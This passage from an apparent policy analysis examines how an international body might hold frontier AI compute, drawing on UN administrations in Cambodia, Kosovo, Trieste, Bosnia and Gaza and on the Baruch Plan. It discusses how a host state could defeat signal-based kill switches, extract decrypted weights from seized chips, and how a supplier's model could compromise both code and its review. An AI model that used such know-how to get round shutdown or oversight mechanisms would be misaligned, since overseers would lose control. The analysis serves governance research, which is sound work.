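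In late November, i24NEWS's *Board of Peace threatens to return Gaza oversight to UN* (2026) quoted an unnamed source close to the Board, who said it would "return the keys to the UN" if Israel did not either help remove Hamas by agreement or remove it by force. A week later, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mladenov Presses Netanyahu to Honor Gaza Commitments* (2026) cited an Israeli official and two other sources who said that Nickolay Mladenov, the Board's director-general, had given Netanyahu a similar warning. As of 4 December, the Board had announced no decision to return oversight of Gaza to the UN, and Mladenov was still describing the next steps of the plan.

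On 29 November, Israel's caretaker government approved an "initial pilot" of the stabilisation force and signed an agreement on the force's legal status, which Mladenov welcomed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*. The approved mandate was narrower than the Council's, as Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026) pointed out. Israel's Foreign Ministry said the force's only mission would be to disarm Hamas, whereas the Council had also told it to secure border areas, protect aid deliveries and train a new police force. Israel could decide which of these tasks the force would be allowed into Gaza to do, even though it could not amend the resolution.

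The force's first deployment will be small. Its American commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, said on 3 December that up to 500 personnel would go to Rafah within 60 days (Cornwell 2026, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*). Rafah is largely destroyed and under Israeli military control, so the force will begin in an area that Hamas does not run. It expects to spend its first weeks setting up a base and securing itself and the roads (Slayton 2026, *US-led military coalition is deploying to Gaza, Army general says*). Officials disagreed about which countries would take part. Israel's foreign minister named Morocco and Uganda, while Jeffers named the United States, Morocco, Kosovo and Albania.

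By 4 December, almost half of the period authorised by the Council had passed, and neither the force nor the committee was in Gaza. Mladenov told the Associated Press that day that the force should enter in 30 to 60 days and that police training in Egypt would begin "very soon". Both steps would prepare for the committee to enter in phases. Israel was about to learn who would lead its next government, which might revise what the caretaker government had approved.

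The UN had about one soldier for every 40 of Eastern Slavonia's pre-war inhabitants, while a force of 500 in Gaza would have about one for every 4,000. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the Gaza force could grow and the plan leaves ordinary policing to Palestinians. Even so, a force of that size cannot disarm Hamas against its will or make Israel withdraw. It will need the consent of both, as the force in Eastern Slavonia needed Serbia's and Croatia's.

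It is hard to tell why Israel gave way when it did, because the reported warning came only days before the approval, but American pressure had been building for months. At the Security Council on 30 November, the American ambassador publicly urged Israel to let the committee in. The source who spoke to i24NEWS said the Board's departure would hurt Israel because Hamas would stay in power and responsibility would return to the UN, with a more critical US Congress watching. If that is right, the Board's influence came mostly from its connection to Washington, and an administrator without such a backer would have had much less leverage.

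### A data centre on a member's soil

The AI Futures Project recommends testing AI policies by writing a detailed, plausible scenario in which they succeed, and thinks most proposals would fail that test. For a custody body, writing a scenario in which the host state changes its mind is just as useful.

The host government might seize the data centre by sending soldiers to remove the foreign guards, take over the control room and order the engineers to keep working. Or it might obstruct the international body gradually, by refusing visas to inspectors, holding spare parts at customs and insisting that its own security service approve every employee. The cases suggest that obstruction is more likely, at least at first. South Africa only had to refuse permission to land, and Israel only had to postpone decisions. A government that obstructs can also blame procedure or security, which makes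 it harder for the other members to agree that it has broken the treaty.

International guards could keep out thieves, protesters and perhaps a local police force. They could not hold a site against a great power's army, just as the UN could not have held Eastern Slavonia against Croatia. The host could also ask them to leave. Egypt did this in May 1967, and the UN Secretary-General withdrew the UN force on its border with Israel, which was there with Egypt's consent. War broke out less than three weeks later. A treaty could deny the host the right to expel the guards, but a host prepared to seize the site would probably break that promise too.

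Guarding a data centre is easier in one respect than guarding a territory, because the guards need to hold out only long enough for someone to order the model erased. A custody body can erase its copy in minutes and perhaps disable its chips, an option that a territorial administrator doesn't have with a province. If the guards came from several countries, the host also couldn't seize the site quietly, since it would have to detain or fight foreign soldiers.

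The host could also apply pressure by cutting off the site's electricity. A site that uses gigawatts cannot run for long on batteries, and its own generators would still need fuel. A power cut would stop everyone, including the host, from using the site, so threatening one could help the host win concessions but would do little to help it get the models.

The other members could cut off the host's supply of new chips, especially if they included the Netherlands and Taiwan. This would hurt a host that planned to stay at the frontier for years. It would do little in the first months, when a seized lead is worth most, because the chips already at the site would keep working. It would also depend on governments stopping their own companies from selling, and the Namibian council's decree on natural resources failed because governments did not do this. Chip exports are easier to control than uranium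 was, because so few companies make chipmaking equipment, but those companies would lose a very large customer.

Copies of the weights in other countries would protect the members against losing the model. If the host seized the site, the others could run their own copies, as long as they had enough chips. But each readable copy is another site to guard against theft. The body can avoid most of this risk by encrypting the copies and dividing the key.

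### What the proposals offer

A neutral site, such as the one in Singapore that Hausenloy and his co-authors suggest, would put the data centre in a country that could not easily exploit it alone. The danger would then come from outside, as it did in Danzig, which Germany annexed on the first day of the Second World War despite the League's protection. A great power could also pressure a small host more easily, and the international body could not defend it. Neutrality seems to help most when several great powers each want to stop the others from taking the site and could respond if one did.

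Forethought's plan puts half the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries. This limits what a single host can seize, but the seized half would still be useful. Suppose the project had a million chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and used them at 40% of that speed, a reasonable rate for large training runs. A host with all the chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, the size above which Forethought's treaty requires permission, in about 29 days, and a host with half of them would need about 58. The other members would have as many chips as the host, so seizure would start a race between equals instead of giving the host a monopoly. This is a real improvement over keeping all the chips in one country, provided that enough of the engineers are also outside the host country.

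Forethought also wants the founders to share control of the model weights, so that decrypting the weights requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six if there are nine. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. The project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the decryption key, and give each founder its value at a different point. Any six founders could combine their points to calculate the polynomial and therefore the key, but five would learn nothing about the key because their points are consistent with every possible value of it.

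Shared keys protect a model's weights in storage. But chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so a host that seizes a running data centre may be able to extract them. Chips can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but someone with physical access to the machine can attack it in many more ways than an intruder on the network. Shared keys also don't stop the host from training a new model on the seized chips with engineers who built the last one. They are therefore a good safeguard against a founder secretly copying the weights, but a weaker one against a founder seizing the data centre.

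Forethought proposes giving the founders' leaders kill switches, which could fill part of this gap, depending on how they work. A switch that stops the chips when a signal arrives is easy to defeat, because the host can cut the cable before seizing the chips. Chips could instead require a recent licence signed by the members and stop when it expires. Cutting the cable would then block renewal, so the host would have to defeat the mechanism in the hardware itself, which might take months if it were well designed. No one has yet built a version reliable enough to base a treaty on, and a lost connection or a quarrel among the members could shut down services that hospitals and companies rely on.

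Expiring licences would also be the best answer to obstruction. Nobody will destroy data centres worth tens of billions of dollars over a few delayed visas, so a kill switch is a poor threat in such cases. Members could instead agree in advance that the licences would cover fewer chips for each week inspectors were kept out, so that the host would lose something by delaying. In Gaza, delay mainly hurt people living in tents, and the Board could only write reports and warn that it might leave. A custody body's threat to leave would have even less effect if the host would then keep the chips.

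The collective off-switch in the plan for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources raises the same technical problem, and a political one, because the host would be among the states that must agree to use it. If the decision had to be unanimous, any member could veto the switch's use against itself. Letting a single member use it would expose everybody to blackmail or error. Requiring the agreement of several members, excluding the state under suspicion, would avoid both outcomes, but great powers may not accept a rule that lets others turn off their machines.

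Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" instead of guards and shared keys. The AI Futures Project wants governments to enter this arrangement deliberately. It doesn't require anyone to live at the site with the host's permission, and a great power can threaten to destroy another great power's compute, which an international guard force cannot do. Croatia played a similar role in Eastern Slavonia, where its ability to use force from outside gave the side holding the territory a reason to keep its word.

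A threat to strike data centres may be less credible than Croatia's threat to take a region that nearly every government recognised as Croatian and that Serbia had decided not to fight for. A strike on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, so a rival might hesitate to carry it out over anything short of an obvious breakout, and the host might count on that. The threat also works only against chips whose location is known, and as algorithms improve, a government could do more with small hidden clusters. Countries that couldn't carry out a strike themselves would depend on the judgement of those that could.

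For a custody body hosted by a great power, the most promising protection looks like a combination of chip licences that expire and data centres spread across several countries. These reduce what the host could gain by seizing a site, and they work without anyone having to defeat its army. Both depend on decisions made before the data centres are built. If the chips are installed without expiring licences, and most of them are on one member's soil, the other members would be asking that state to give up control it already has, much as the UN asked South Africa to give up Namibia.

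## Local capture

Local capture happens when local actors steer the decisions of an administration that was sent to govern them and depends on them. The people who run a custody body's chips could capture it in this way by deciding how the body uses the chips. Expiring licences and scattered data centres would not prevent this, though they might keep a host state from taking the chips.

Capture differs from corruption, in which an official sells a decision for money or favours. A captured administrator may be honest and give way to local actors because it has no other means of getting the work done. Some local influence is also legitimate. Timorese leaders, for example, openly demanded cabinet seats on behalf of a people with a right to govern itself. Capture is harder to detect than open resistance. When South Africa refused to let the UN's council into Namibia, everyone could see that the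 council governed nothing. Under capture, local actors appear to cooperate and the administrator can report progress. A rough test is whether the administrator could have decided otherwise and withstood the consequences.

### How administrators lose control

Local capture usually starts because the administrator has few people who know the language, the files or the local alliances, while the existing officials know all three. The administrator also has little time, because the governments paying for the administration want an election or working public services within months. The quickest way to produce these is to work through whoever already runs the place. Those people ask for money, jobs or recognition in return, or for the administrator to overlook something. Each concession strengthens them, so reforms they dislike become harder to impose later.

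The political scientists Michael Barnett and Christoph Zürcher modeled this process as bargaining among three groups, which Barnett (2009) describes in *State Fragility, the Peacebuilder's Contract, and the Search for the Least Bad State*. Peacebuilders want liberal reforms, but they put stability first because they have limited resources and want few casualties. State elites, who hold the capital, want to stay in power and need money to pay supporters and buy off challengers. Local elites outside the capital want autonomy, and war has often strengthened them, because people turned to them when state services collapsed.

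Barnett simplifies this to a game between the peacebuilders and the state elites, with four possible outcomes. The table shows how each side ranks them, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Outcome | What happens | Peacebuilders | State elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Elites accept the reforms as offered | 1 | 4 |
| Compromised | Both sides adjust, and reforms spare the elites' power base | 2 | 2 |
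| Confrontational | One side threatens or uses coercion, or the peacebuilders threaten to leave | 3 | 3 |
| Captured | Elites direct the aid entirely to their own ends | 4 | 1 |

Peacebuilders and local elites would each rather have a confrontation than accept the other's preferred outcome. Compromise is the only result both prefer to confrontation, and once reached, neither has much reason to abandon it. Barnett calls this bargain the "peacebuilder's contract". The elites get resources and international standing, while the peacebuilders get stability and a public endorsement of their reforms. The country may then acquire the ceremonies of democracy without any shift in power. Barnett thinks even the ceremonies have some value, because reformers can hold leaders to their public promises.

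Barnett reserves "captured" for the extreme case, but his compromise also involves some local capture in the broader sense. How much depends on whether the peacebuilders really prefer a confrontation to full capture. An administrator that cannot accept failure may prefer full capture, and if the elites know this, they have little reason to settle for a compromise. Barnett accepts that capture is more likely in very violent places, where aid workers need militias' permission to reach people.

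The mandate can also give local actors leverage. *Weapons of the Weak State* describes the agreement between an international organisation and a host government as an incomplete contract. The agreement cannot specify everything in advance, so the two sides keep negotiating during the mission, and the host can resist or alter the work.

### Cambodia

The UN mission in Cambodia had strong powers on paper. The Paris agreements of 1991 gave it direct control of five fields and let it take charge of any other agency that might influence the election. Keller (2005), in *Case Study – Cambodia*, notes that it did so in education, health, agriculture, energy and communications. According to UNMAS, the UN's mine-action service, the mission could also put its own staff in government offices with unrestricted access to information, and remove or reassign officials.

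Four factions had signed the agreements, but only the State of Cambodia, installed by Vietnam and led by Hun Sen, had a full government for the UN to control. The royalist party FUNCINPEC and a smaller non-communist group had almost no administration. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement responsible for mass killings in the 1970s, kept the UN's administrators out of its areas. Hun Sen's officials therefore saw UN control as discrimination, and Findlay, in a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, accepts that it largely was.

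The officials seldom refused outright. The political scientist Michael Doyle, quoted in Barma's *International Intervention and Elite Incentives*, wrote that the regime "simply administered around" the UN. The Foreign Ministry negotiated an aviation agreement with Malaysia without involving the UN. The security forces reportedly went underground and kept in touch by mobile phone. Senior officials told ministries and provincial governments how to avoid cooperating, according to a UN progress report that Barma cites.

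The UN was badly placed to stop this. Its staff did not start work in the ministries until July 1992, four months after the mission began. Lyndall McLean, the deputy head of civil administration, complained that the mandate set out what to control but not how, and that most of the guidelines came too late. The staff were supposed to monitor all the media and examine every financial record and administrative decision. McLean thought their lack of language skills alone made this unrealistic.

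Accounts differ on how completely the UN failed. McLean thought financial control had "failed abjectly", but a 1994 conference concluded that the mission had done well in finance and foreign affairs, and less well in security and defence. By March 1993 Hun Sen was comparing the UN's methods to those of Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, which suggests that the checks had begun to have an effect.

The mission's head, the Japanese diplomat Yasushi Akashi, rarely used his power to dismiss officials. He said the threat was often enough, but Hun Sen's government increasingly refused to remove people at his request. In January 1993 Akashi appointed a special prosecutor. The UN arrested three suspects and had to set up its own jail to hold them. The government's judges would not try the cases, and the suspects were still awaiting trial when the mission left.

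Akashi had made the election his priority. The Khmer Rouge had pulled out of the process, so he needed to keep Hun Sen's party, the Cambodian People's Party (CPP), in it. Gérard Porcell, who ran the UN's civil administration, announced his resignation in February 1993, frustrated that the mission lacked "the political will to apply the peace accords". In Barnett's terms, Akashi feared a confrontation more than a large degree of capture.

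The CPP still lost the May 1993 election, winning 51 of the 120 seats to FUNCINPEC's 58. About 90% of registered voters took part. The CPP alleged massive fraud, but the UN investigated the allegation and found it baseless. One CPP faction briefly declared a secession. FUNCINPEC's leader, Prince Norodom Ranariddh, then agreed to share power, becoming first prime minister with Hun Sen as second. The assembly's two-thirds majority rule gave the CPP a veto.

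The CPP also kept control of the police and every province, including those where it had lost the election. When FUNCINPEC appointed governors, their staff ignored them and took instructions from the CPP. In July 1997 troops loyal to Hun Sen defeated the royalist forces and drove Ranariddh into exile.

Akashi defended the coalition as "practical wisdom", since the CPP had 14 years of administrative experience and controlled much of the army and police. Findlay calls the election the freest and fairest in Cambodia's history. The UN registered 4.6 million people and convinced them that their votes would be secret, despite widespread intimidation. Keller considers the whole mission a success, partly because it left behind a stable government under democratic law, but that description is hard to reconcile with the coup of 1997.

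The UN organised the election itself. More than 450 UN volunteers supervised about 4,000 Cambodians who registered voters, and the mission ran the polling. In the ministries, it had to supervise people who worked for one of the competing parties. The mission succeeded in holding the election with its own staff but mostly failed to control an administration it did not run. Although the election settled who had the right to govern, the CPP's hold on the administration largely determined who actually governed.

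Barma believes the UN missed its chance to separate the state from the party. A tougher approach might instead have driven the CPP out of the process, leaving the UN with neither control nor an election. Its best chance of working would probably have been in the first months, when Hun Sen's government still needed the international recognition that taking part would bring.

### Kosovo's rival administrations

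In Kosovo the UN had full power to govern, but others had started governing before its officials arrived. Hashim Thaçi, the political leader of the Kosovo Liberation Army, headed a self-proclaimed provisional government that had used the months of NATO bombing to plan its takeover of the municipalities. It set up administrations in 27 of the 29 municipalities, according to International Crisis Group's *Waiting for UNMIK* (1999). An older Albanian government under Ibrahim Rugova also claimed authority, but International Crisis Group reported that it could no longer perform any of its functions.

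The Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR) described how the UN was still recruiting some 2,000 international staff while Thaçi's government was appointing mayors. The UN sent officials to individual municipalities only in September, often just one person with no permanent office. International Crisis Group thought the UN might have taken over without opposition in mid-June but could no longer do so by October.

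The UN could not recognise the mayors but had to work with them every day. Many were experienced administrators working without pay. In some places people extorted "donations" in the Kosovo Liberation Army's name. The International Crisis Group advised the UN to keep political authority for itself and use the mayors as a non-political executive, with an advisory board as a counterweight.

In December 1999 the UN made a similar bargain with the national leaders. According to ReliefWeb's *UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK)* (1999), Thaçi, Rugova and a third Albanian leader agreed to join a council with four UN officials and a Kosovo Serb, and a UN official and a local representative would jointly head each department. In return, they would dissolve their own institutions by 31 January. AIM's *Abolishment of Parallel Institutions* (2000) reported that the Albanian leaders took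 this seriously only after an ultimatum.

UNMIK's *Interim Administrative Council Names First Parties To Co-Head Departments* shows that the departments went to political parties, so the UN was giving out public offices in return for cooperation. But its Special Representative kept the final decision whenever the council was deadlocked. The UN got a better compromise than it had in Cambodia because the Albanian leaders needed its money and recognition, and NATO troops were in the territory.

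The Kosovo Serbs' institutions depended much less on the UN. *Parallel Structures in Kosovo*, a report by the OSCE, Europe's main regional security organisation, describes Serb courts, schools and hospitals that still answered to Belgrade in 2006 and 2007. In the Pristina area, the Serb health service had as many employees for about 12,000 people as the municipal service had for more than 400,000. The Serb service was in effect a welfare system, and its jobs helped keep Serbs in Kosovo.

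Many Serbs also could not travel safely to the official services or did not trust them. The OSCE therefore advised against closing the Serb institutions by force before Kosovo's status was settled, and recommended improving the official services to reduce demand for the Serb ones. The Serb institutions long outlasted the UN's government. NGO Aktiv's *Non majority Rights in Kosovo* (2025) found that the closure of Serbia-run post and welfare offices had made daily life harder for the people who used them.

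The Serb institutions resisted the UN without capturing it. Their resistance also shows a limit of Barnett's bargain, since an administrator has little to offer people whom someone else already pays. An international administrator might likewise have little to offer an AI company with strong backing from the host government.

### Whom a custody body would depend on

For a custody body, the counterpart of Hun Sen's officials would be the staff of the few AI companies that can train a frontier model. The member states would also want results before they lost their lead.

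Suppose the engineers said that a safety test would delay a new model by two months and that a quicker test would do. The body's directors could overrule them but might be unable to tell whether they were right. Engineers who believe in the project, or expect to return to their company afterwards, might sincerely prefer the quicker test without anyone bribing them.

These engineers would be weaker than the CPP in two ways. They have no army, and they come from competing companies, so a custody body could ask one company's experts to check another's claims. But the body would gradually lose this check under a plan like MAGIC, which bans frontier development outside a single project. After a few years, the only people with recent experience would be those who had worked on that project, and the body would have no independent experts to ask.

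A custody body would probably also rely on the host's security services to vet its staff and warn it about plots to steal model weights. The body could ignore their advice, but a director who did so shortly before a theft would probably lose the job. The host could therefore influence whom the body hired and what foreign inspectors saw, without seizing anything. Some of the host's warnings would be genuine, and the body would struggle to distinguish them from those that merely suited the host.

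Nothing in the territories closely resembles dependence on AI made by the companies under oversight. AI models already write most of Anthropic's code and a large share of Google's, but engineers still direct and review the work.

A custody body would need AI systems to review so much code, and the best ones would come from the companies it was reviewing. The UN would have been in a similar position in Cambodia if the ministries had supplied its interpreters. A flaw in a company's model, deliberate or accidental, could affect both the code and the review of it.

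The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the decision in court. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was such a risk.

The designation does not show that Anthropic misused this ability. The dispute began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Still, the Pentagon has far more money and technical staff than a custody body is likely to have, so if the Pentagon cannot rule out unwanted influence by a supplier, a custody body would find it even harder.

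### Local interference in China

Local actors can also mislead their own national government. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Independent national regulators would license other large models. A red-teaming exercise, which looked for ways the plan could fail, examined how this might work in China.

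It concluded that truly independent regulators were unrealistic there, and that local officials might obstruct even a national government that wanted to comply. Local officials' careers depend on growth, investment and prestige. If an AI company became a regional champion, they might help it shape its safety assessments, filter what regulators heard and delay inspections. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

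The scenario is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from factory pollution, and China's central government could monitor a few very large data centres more easily than thousands of factories. American states and towns that rely on a data centre for tax revenue could have similar motives. One suggestion from the red-teaming exercise was to rely less on the regulators' independence and more on technical competence and outside verification, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside national agencies. Another option considered was to give the Communist Party a more direct role, which might restrain local officials but would make an international body even more dependent on the host government.

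### Which remedies would help

A custody body could reduce its dependence by hiring its own engineers, but it would need them from the start. In Kosovo, the mayors were already established by the time the UN had people in the municipalities. The engineers would also need the right skills, since the UN in Cambodia recruited some unqualified staff and could not read much of what it was supposed to check. A custody body would therefore have to recruit and train a technical team before taking over any data centre, and pay salaries close to what the companies offer.

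Rotating staff is a more doubtful remedy. Rotation would make it harder for inspectors to grow too close to the people they oversee, but it would also remove them just as they had learned enough to be useful. In Kosovo, the UN's first head of civil administration left after a few months, and the International Crisis Group thought changes at the top had not helped. It would make more sense to rotate the inspectors who deal with a company every day and keep the senior technical experts in place.

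A custody body with several suppliers would at least have an alternative to any one of them. The UN had no alternative in Cambodia, where only one faction could run the ministries. But rival suppliers may also protect one another. After 1993, FUNCINPEC and the CPP both gave state jobs to their supporters, and both blocked civil service reforms that threatened those jobs. Competing AI companies might expose each other's mistakes and still unite against stricter oversight. A custody body could use one company's models to review another's code, as long as its own engineers checked a sample of the results.

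Outside auditors can find evidence of capture, but they cannot end it alone. In January 1993 the UN in Cambodia set up a mobile team to check local administrations at random. The documents it obtained showed "widespread and persistent use" of the state for the CPP's campaign. The UN then had to ask the same government to remove the officials responsible. An audit of a data centre would be more effective if the custody body could respond without the company's help, for example by letting some chip licences expire.

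Cambodia's election suggests that a custody body should do the most important tasks itself. It could let companies do most of the engineering while its own staff held the encryption keys, renewed the chip licences and kept the record of every training run. These jobs need far fewer people than building a model, but the staff would still have to understand the runs well enough to know when to refuse a licence.

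A custody body's directors would also have to be able to withstand a refusal by its engineers. Akashi could not risk the election falling through, and this weakened every threat he made. If hospitals and governments relied on the body's newest model, its directors would find it just as hard to shut that model down. They could keep an older, well-tested model ready to take over, so that a dispute with the engineers would leave users with a somewhat worse service instead of none.

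## Great-power vetoes

A custody body's directors also depend on the member states that created it. A powerful member can stop the body by withholding agreement, without seizing its data centres or winning over its engineers. A decision that one member can block this way is a veto point, and an international administration usually has five.

| Veto point | What members must agree on | Where it stopped or delayed a body |
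|---|---|---|
| Founding | Whether the body will exist, and with what powers | The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946 |
| Appointing its head | Who will run it | Trieste, 1947–1954; Bosnia, 2026 |
| Daily decisions | Orders, budgets and timetables | Gaza, where Israel must agree to the timetable for its own withdrawal |
| Enforcement | What happens to a state that defies it | Namibia, 1967–1988 |
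| Closure | When it ends | Kosovo, where the mandate outlived the UN's government |

None of the Security Council's five permanent members vetoed the UN administrations in Eastern Slavonia and East Timor, since none much wanted them to fail. A great power that doesn't support a body can also abstain and let it be created, as China did on Kosovo in 1999 and as China and Russia did on Gaza.

Avoiding a veto when an international body is created may only postpone it. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created the UN's council for Namibia in 1967, with the United States, Britain and France abstaining. In 1975, 1976 and 1981, the same three states vetoed Security Council proposals for binding measures to make South Africa leave Namibia.

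For AI, a late veto is more dangerous than an early one, because a custody body that loses its director in its second year may already hold much of the world's frontier compute, while one that fails at its founding never holds any.

### Trieste

After the Second World War, Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed Trieste, a port at the head of the Adriatic. The victors compromised on a free territory belonging to neither. On 10 January 1947 the Security Council accepted responsibility for its independence by ten votes to none, with Australia abstaining. The Council was to choose a governor after consulting Italy and Yugoslavia, and the governor could not be a citizen of either country or of the territory.

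Until a governor took office, the armies already there would stay in charge. British and American officers governed the city and its surroundings, and Yugoslav officers governed the countryside to the south. Most of the foreign troops would have to leave within months of the governor's arrival, so any power that preferred to keep troops there had a reason to object to every candidate.

At first the Soviet Union backed its ally Yugoslavia, while the Western powers wanted a governor who would keep the Yugoslavs out of Trieste. The Security Council discussed candidates through 1947 without agreeing on one. In March 1948, a few weeks before an Italian election that the Communists might have won, the United States, Britain and France proposed giving the whole territory to Italy, so they no longer wanted a governor.

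Three months later Yugoslavia broke with Moscow, and the Soviet Union changed its position too. It now had little reason to protect Yugoslav claims, and appointing a governor would get British and American troops out of the Adriatic. In 1949 the Soviet Union nominated a Swiss colonel, Hermann Flückiger. Only the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted for him. The other nine members abstained, so the nomination failed without a veto.

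The Western powers had promised Italy territory held by Yugoslavia, a Communist state that they now wanted to keep out of Soviet hands. In October 1954 Italy, Yugoslavia, Britain and the United States resolved this problem by agreeing in London to partition the Free Territory of Trieste. Italy would take over the zone containing the city and Yugoslavia would keep the other, with small changes to the line between them. The Soviet Union told the Security Council that it took note of the agreement.

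The veto explains only part of this failure. For about a year both blocs wanted a governor but disagreed about who it should be, and after that at least one bloc was always content to have none. Naming the first governor in the treaty might have helped, because in early 1947 the powers still wanted the compromise, but disagreement over the name might also have prevented them from concluding the treaty.

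### Bosnia in 2026

In Bosnia, keeping the Security Council out of the choice of High Representative worked as a way around a Russian veto. The Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council, a smaller group of governments and organisations, makes the appointment. In 2021 it chose Christian Schmidt, a German politician, over Russian objections and without the Security Council's approval. Republika Srpska disputed his legitimacy for that reason, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. Russia and China then asked the Security Council to close the office within a year, but only they voted in favour.

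It did not work as a way around Washington. Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026. His office, OHR, called the decision personal in *Christian Schmidt concludes his mandate as High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), but BSS's *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy* (2026) reported that he spoke of "huge and unexpected" American pressure. Daily Sabah's *International envoy for Bosnia quits under reported US pressure* (2026) cited a German newspaper report that linked the pressure to a €1.5 billion US-backed gas pipeline from Croatia.

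The Board met on 3 and 4 June to choose a successor. *Europe and US clash over name* (Spahic, 2026) reported that the United States, supported by its usual non-European partners and Italy, wanted Antonio Zanardi Landi, an Italian diplomat. Germany, France, Britain and the EU wanted René Troccaz, a French diplomat. Washington had previously accepted a European choice, but this time, according to Spahic, it expected the new High Representative to settle a dispute over state-owned property that was holding up the pipeline. *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt* (Rathfelder, 2026) reported that President Trump was reconsidering American support for Bosnia after the meeting failed.

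The governments also disagreed about the High Representative's role. The Europeans wanted the High Representative to have full powers until Bosnia met the agreed conditions for closing the office, while the United States wanted to reduce the office's role gradually and give more responsibility to Bosnian institutions.

A second attempt failed on 30 June. The Board's ambassadors made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting head and set 14 July as the target for a permanent appointment. They told him to operate under the Board's political guidance and to take "all necessary measures" within his mandate if anyone challenged earlier decisions, according to OHR's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026). They failed again on 14 July, set no new date, and noted, without objection, that Crishock would carry on until they agreed (Federalna's *Ambasadori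 UO PIC-a* (2026)).

Little has changed since. In August the journalist Ranko Mavrak saw a tacit understanding between Washington and the EU to leave things as they were, and expected no decision before Bosnia's elections on 4 October (Mahmutović, *Crishock je trebao biti prijelazno rješenje*, 2026). When the Board's political directors met in Sarajevo on 1 December, there was still no consensus, and the office would not confirm that the succession was on the agenda (Federalna, *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a*, 2026). The next day Crishock, still acting head, called for governments to be formed quickly and for a state law on the disputed property (Dnevnik.ba, *Brzo formiranje vlasti i rješavanje pitanja državne imovine ključni za napredak BiH*, 2026).

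Leading members can still block a body outside the Security Council. But the Board overrode Russia in 2021 and would not override the United States five years later, although both objected to the favoured candidate. The difference seems to have been how much the office would lose if the objecting state withdrew. The Europeans also had blocking power, since they stopped Washington's candidate.

The office remains open despite the deadlock. Earlier decisions are still in force, and Crishock said in July that he was ready to intervene if necessary. But the deadlock may have weakened him. Elvis Fejzić, a political scientist in Sarajevo whom Mahmutović interviewed, thought that months without an agreement were undermining the legitimacy of the whole international role in Bosnia. It is also unclear whether the deadlock favors Washington. Crishock is American, but Mavrak described him as part of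 the diplomatic establishment of the Biden years and doubted that the current administration would want him to carry out its plans.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical precedent for AI custody was never established. In March 1946, American officials and scientists led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any national mine or enrichment plant would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what a government intended. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its soil, others would still have plants on theirs. Forethought's plan for dividing data centres rests on the same idea.

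Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the proposal to the UN, added a demand that violators be punished swiftly. The UN Charter allowed a permanent member to veto any sanctions against itself, so Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any change to the veto and proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months.

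Acheson thought Baruch's demand was a mistake because nothing short of war could punish a great power that had decided to build bombs, and the other powers would not need the UN's permission to respond. On this view, Baruch had antagonised the Soviet Union for a right worth very little. Baruch answered that a treaty without penalties would give honest governments a false sense of security.

By December the gap had narrowed slightly. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said the veto need not apply to inspectors' daily work, though it would still apply to punishment. At the end of the month the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

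The plan would probably have failed even without the dispute over punishment. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the last stage, after the Soviet Union had opened its territory to surveys and given up its mines. Western governments would also have had a majority in the authority, which would have decided how much nuclear industry the Soviet Union could have. Congress passed a law in the summer of 1946 that severely restricted sharing nuclear information, even with allies, and the Senate might well have rejected the treaty.

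The order of concessions would be just as awkward for AI. A leading state would want to keep its own models until the custody body worked, and its rivals would be reluctant to reveal their data centres before it gave up those models.

### How large a share can block

In bodies with weighted votes, simple arithmetic shows who has a veto. Suppose a proposal passes if members with at least a share *q* of the votes support it. If a member with share *w* refuses, the proposal can get at most 1 − *w*. It fails when 1 − *w* is less than *q*, so a member can block alone if

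*w* > 1 − *q*.

The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the votes for its most important decisions, so any member with more than 15% can block them. The United States has about 16.5%, and no other country has half as much. When a decision requires unanimity, any member with a vote can block it.

The formula also applies to groups. In 1949 the Security Council had eleven members and needed seven votes to pass a proposal, so any five members could defeat one by withholding support (5/11 is more than 4/11). Nine abstained on Flückiger, four more than needed to block him. The permanent members' veto is a separate rule that does not depend on their share of the votes.

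### Voting rules in the AI proposals

Under Forethought's rules, routine decisions need a majority of the votes and major ones need two-thirds, so it takes more than a third of the votes to block a major decision. If governments bought all the equity set aside for later investors, the groups would have these powers:

| Group | Share of votes | Can block routine decisions | Can block major decisions by votes |
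|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| Eight other founders | 15% | No | No |
| Other founders and countries in good standing | 25% | No | No |
| Later investors | 23% | No | No |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | No | Yes |

Major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one, even if they held only 7% or 8% of the equity. But this requirement appears only in the plan's summary, not in the draft treaty, and without it the smaller founders would have no veto of their own.

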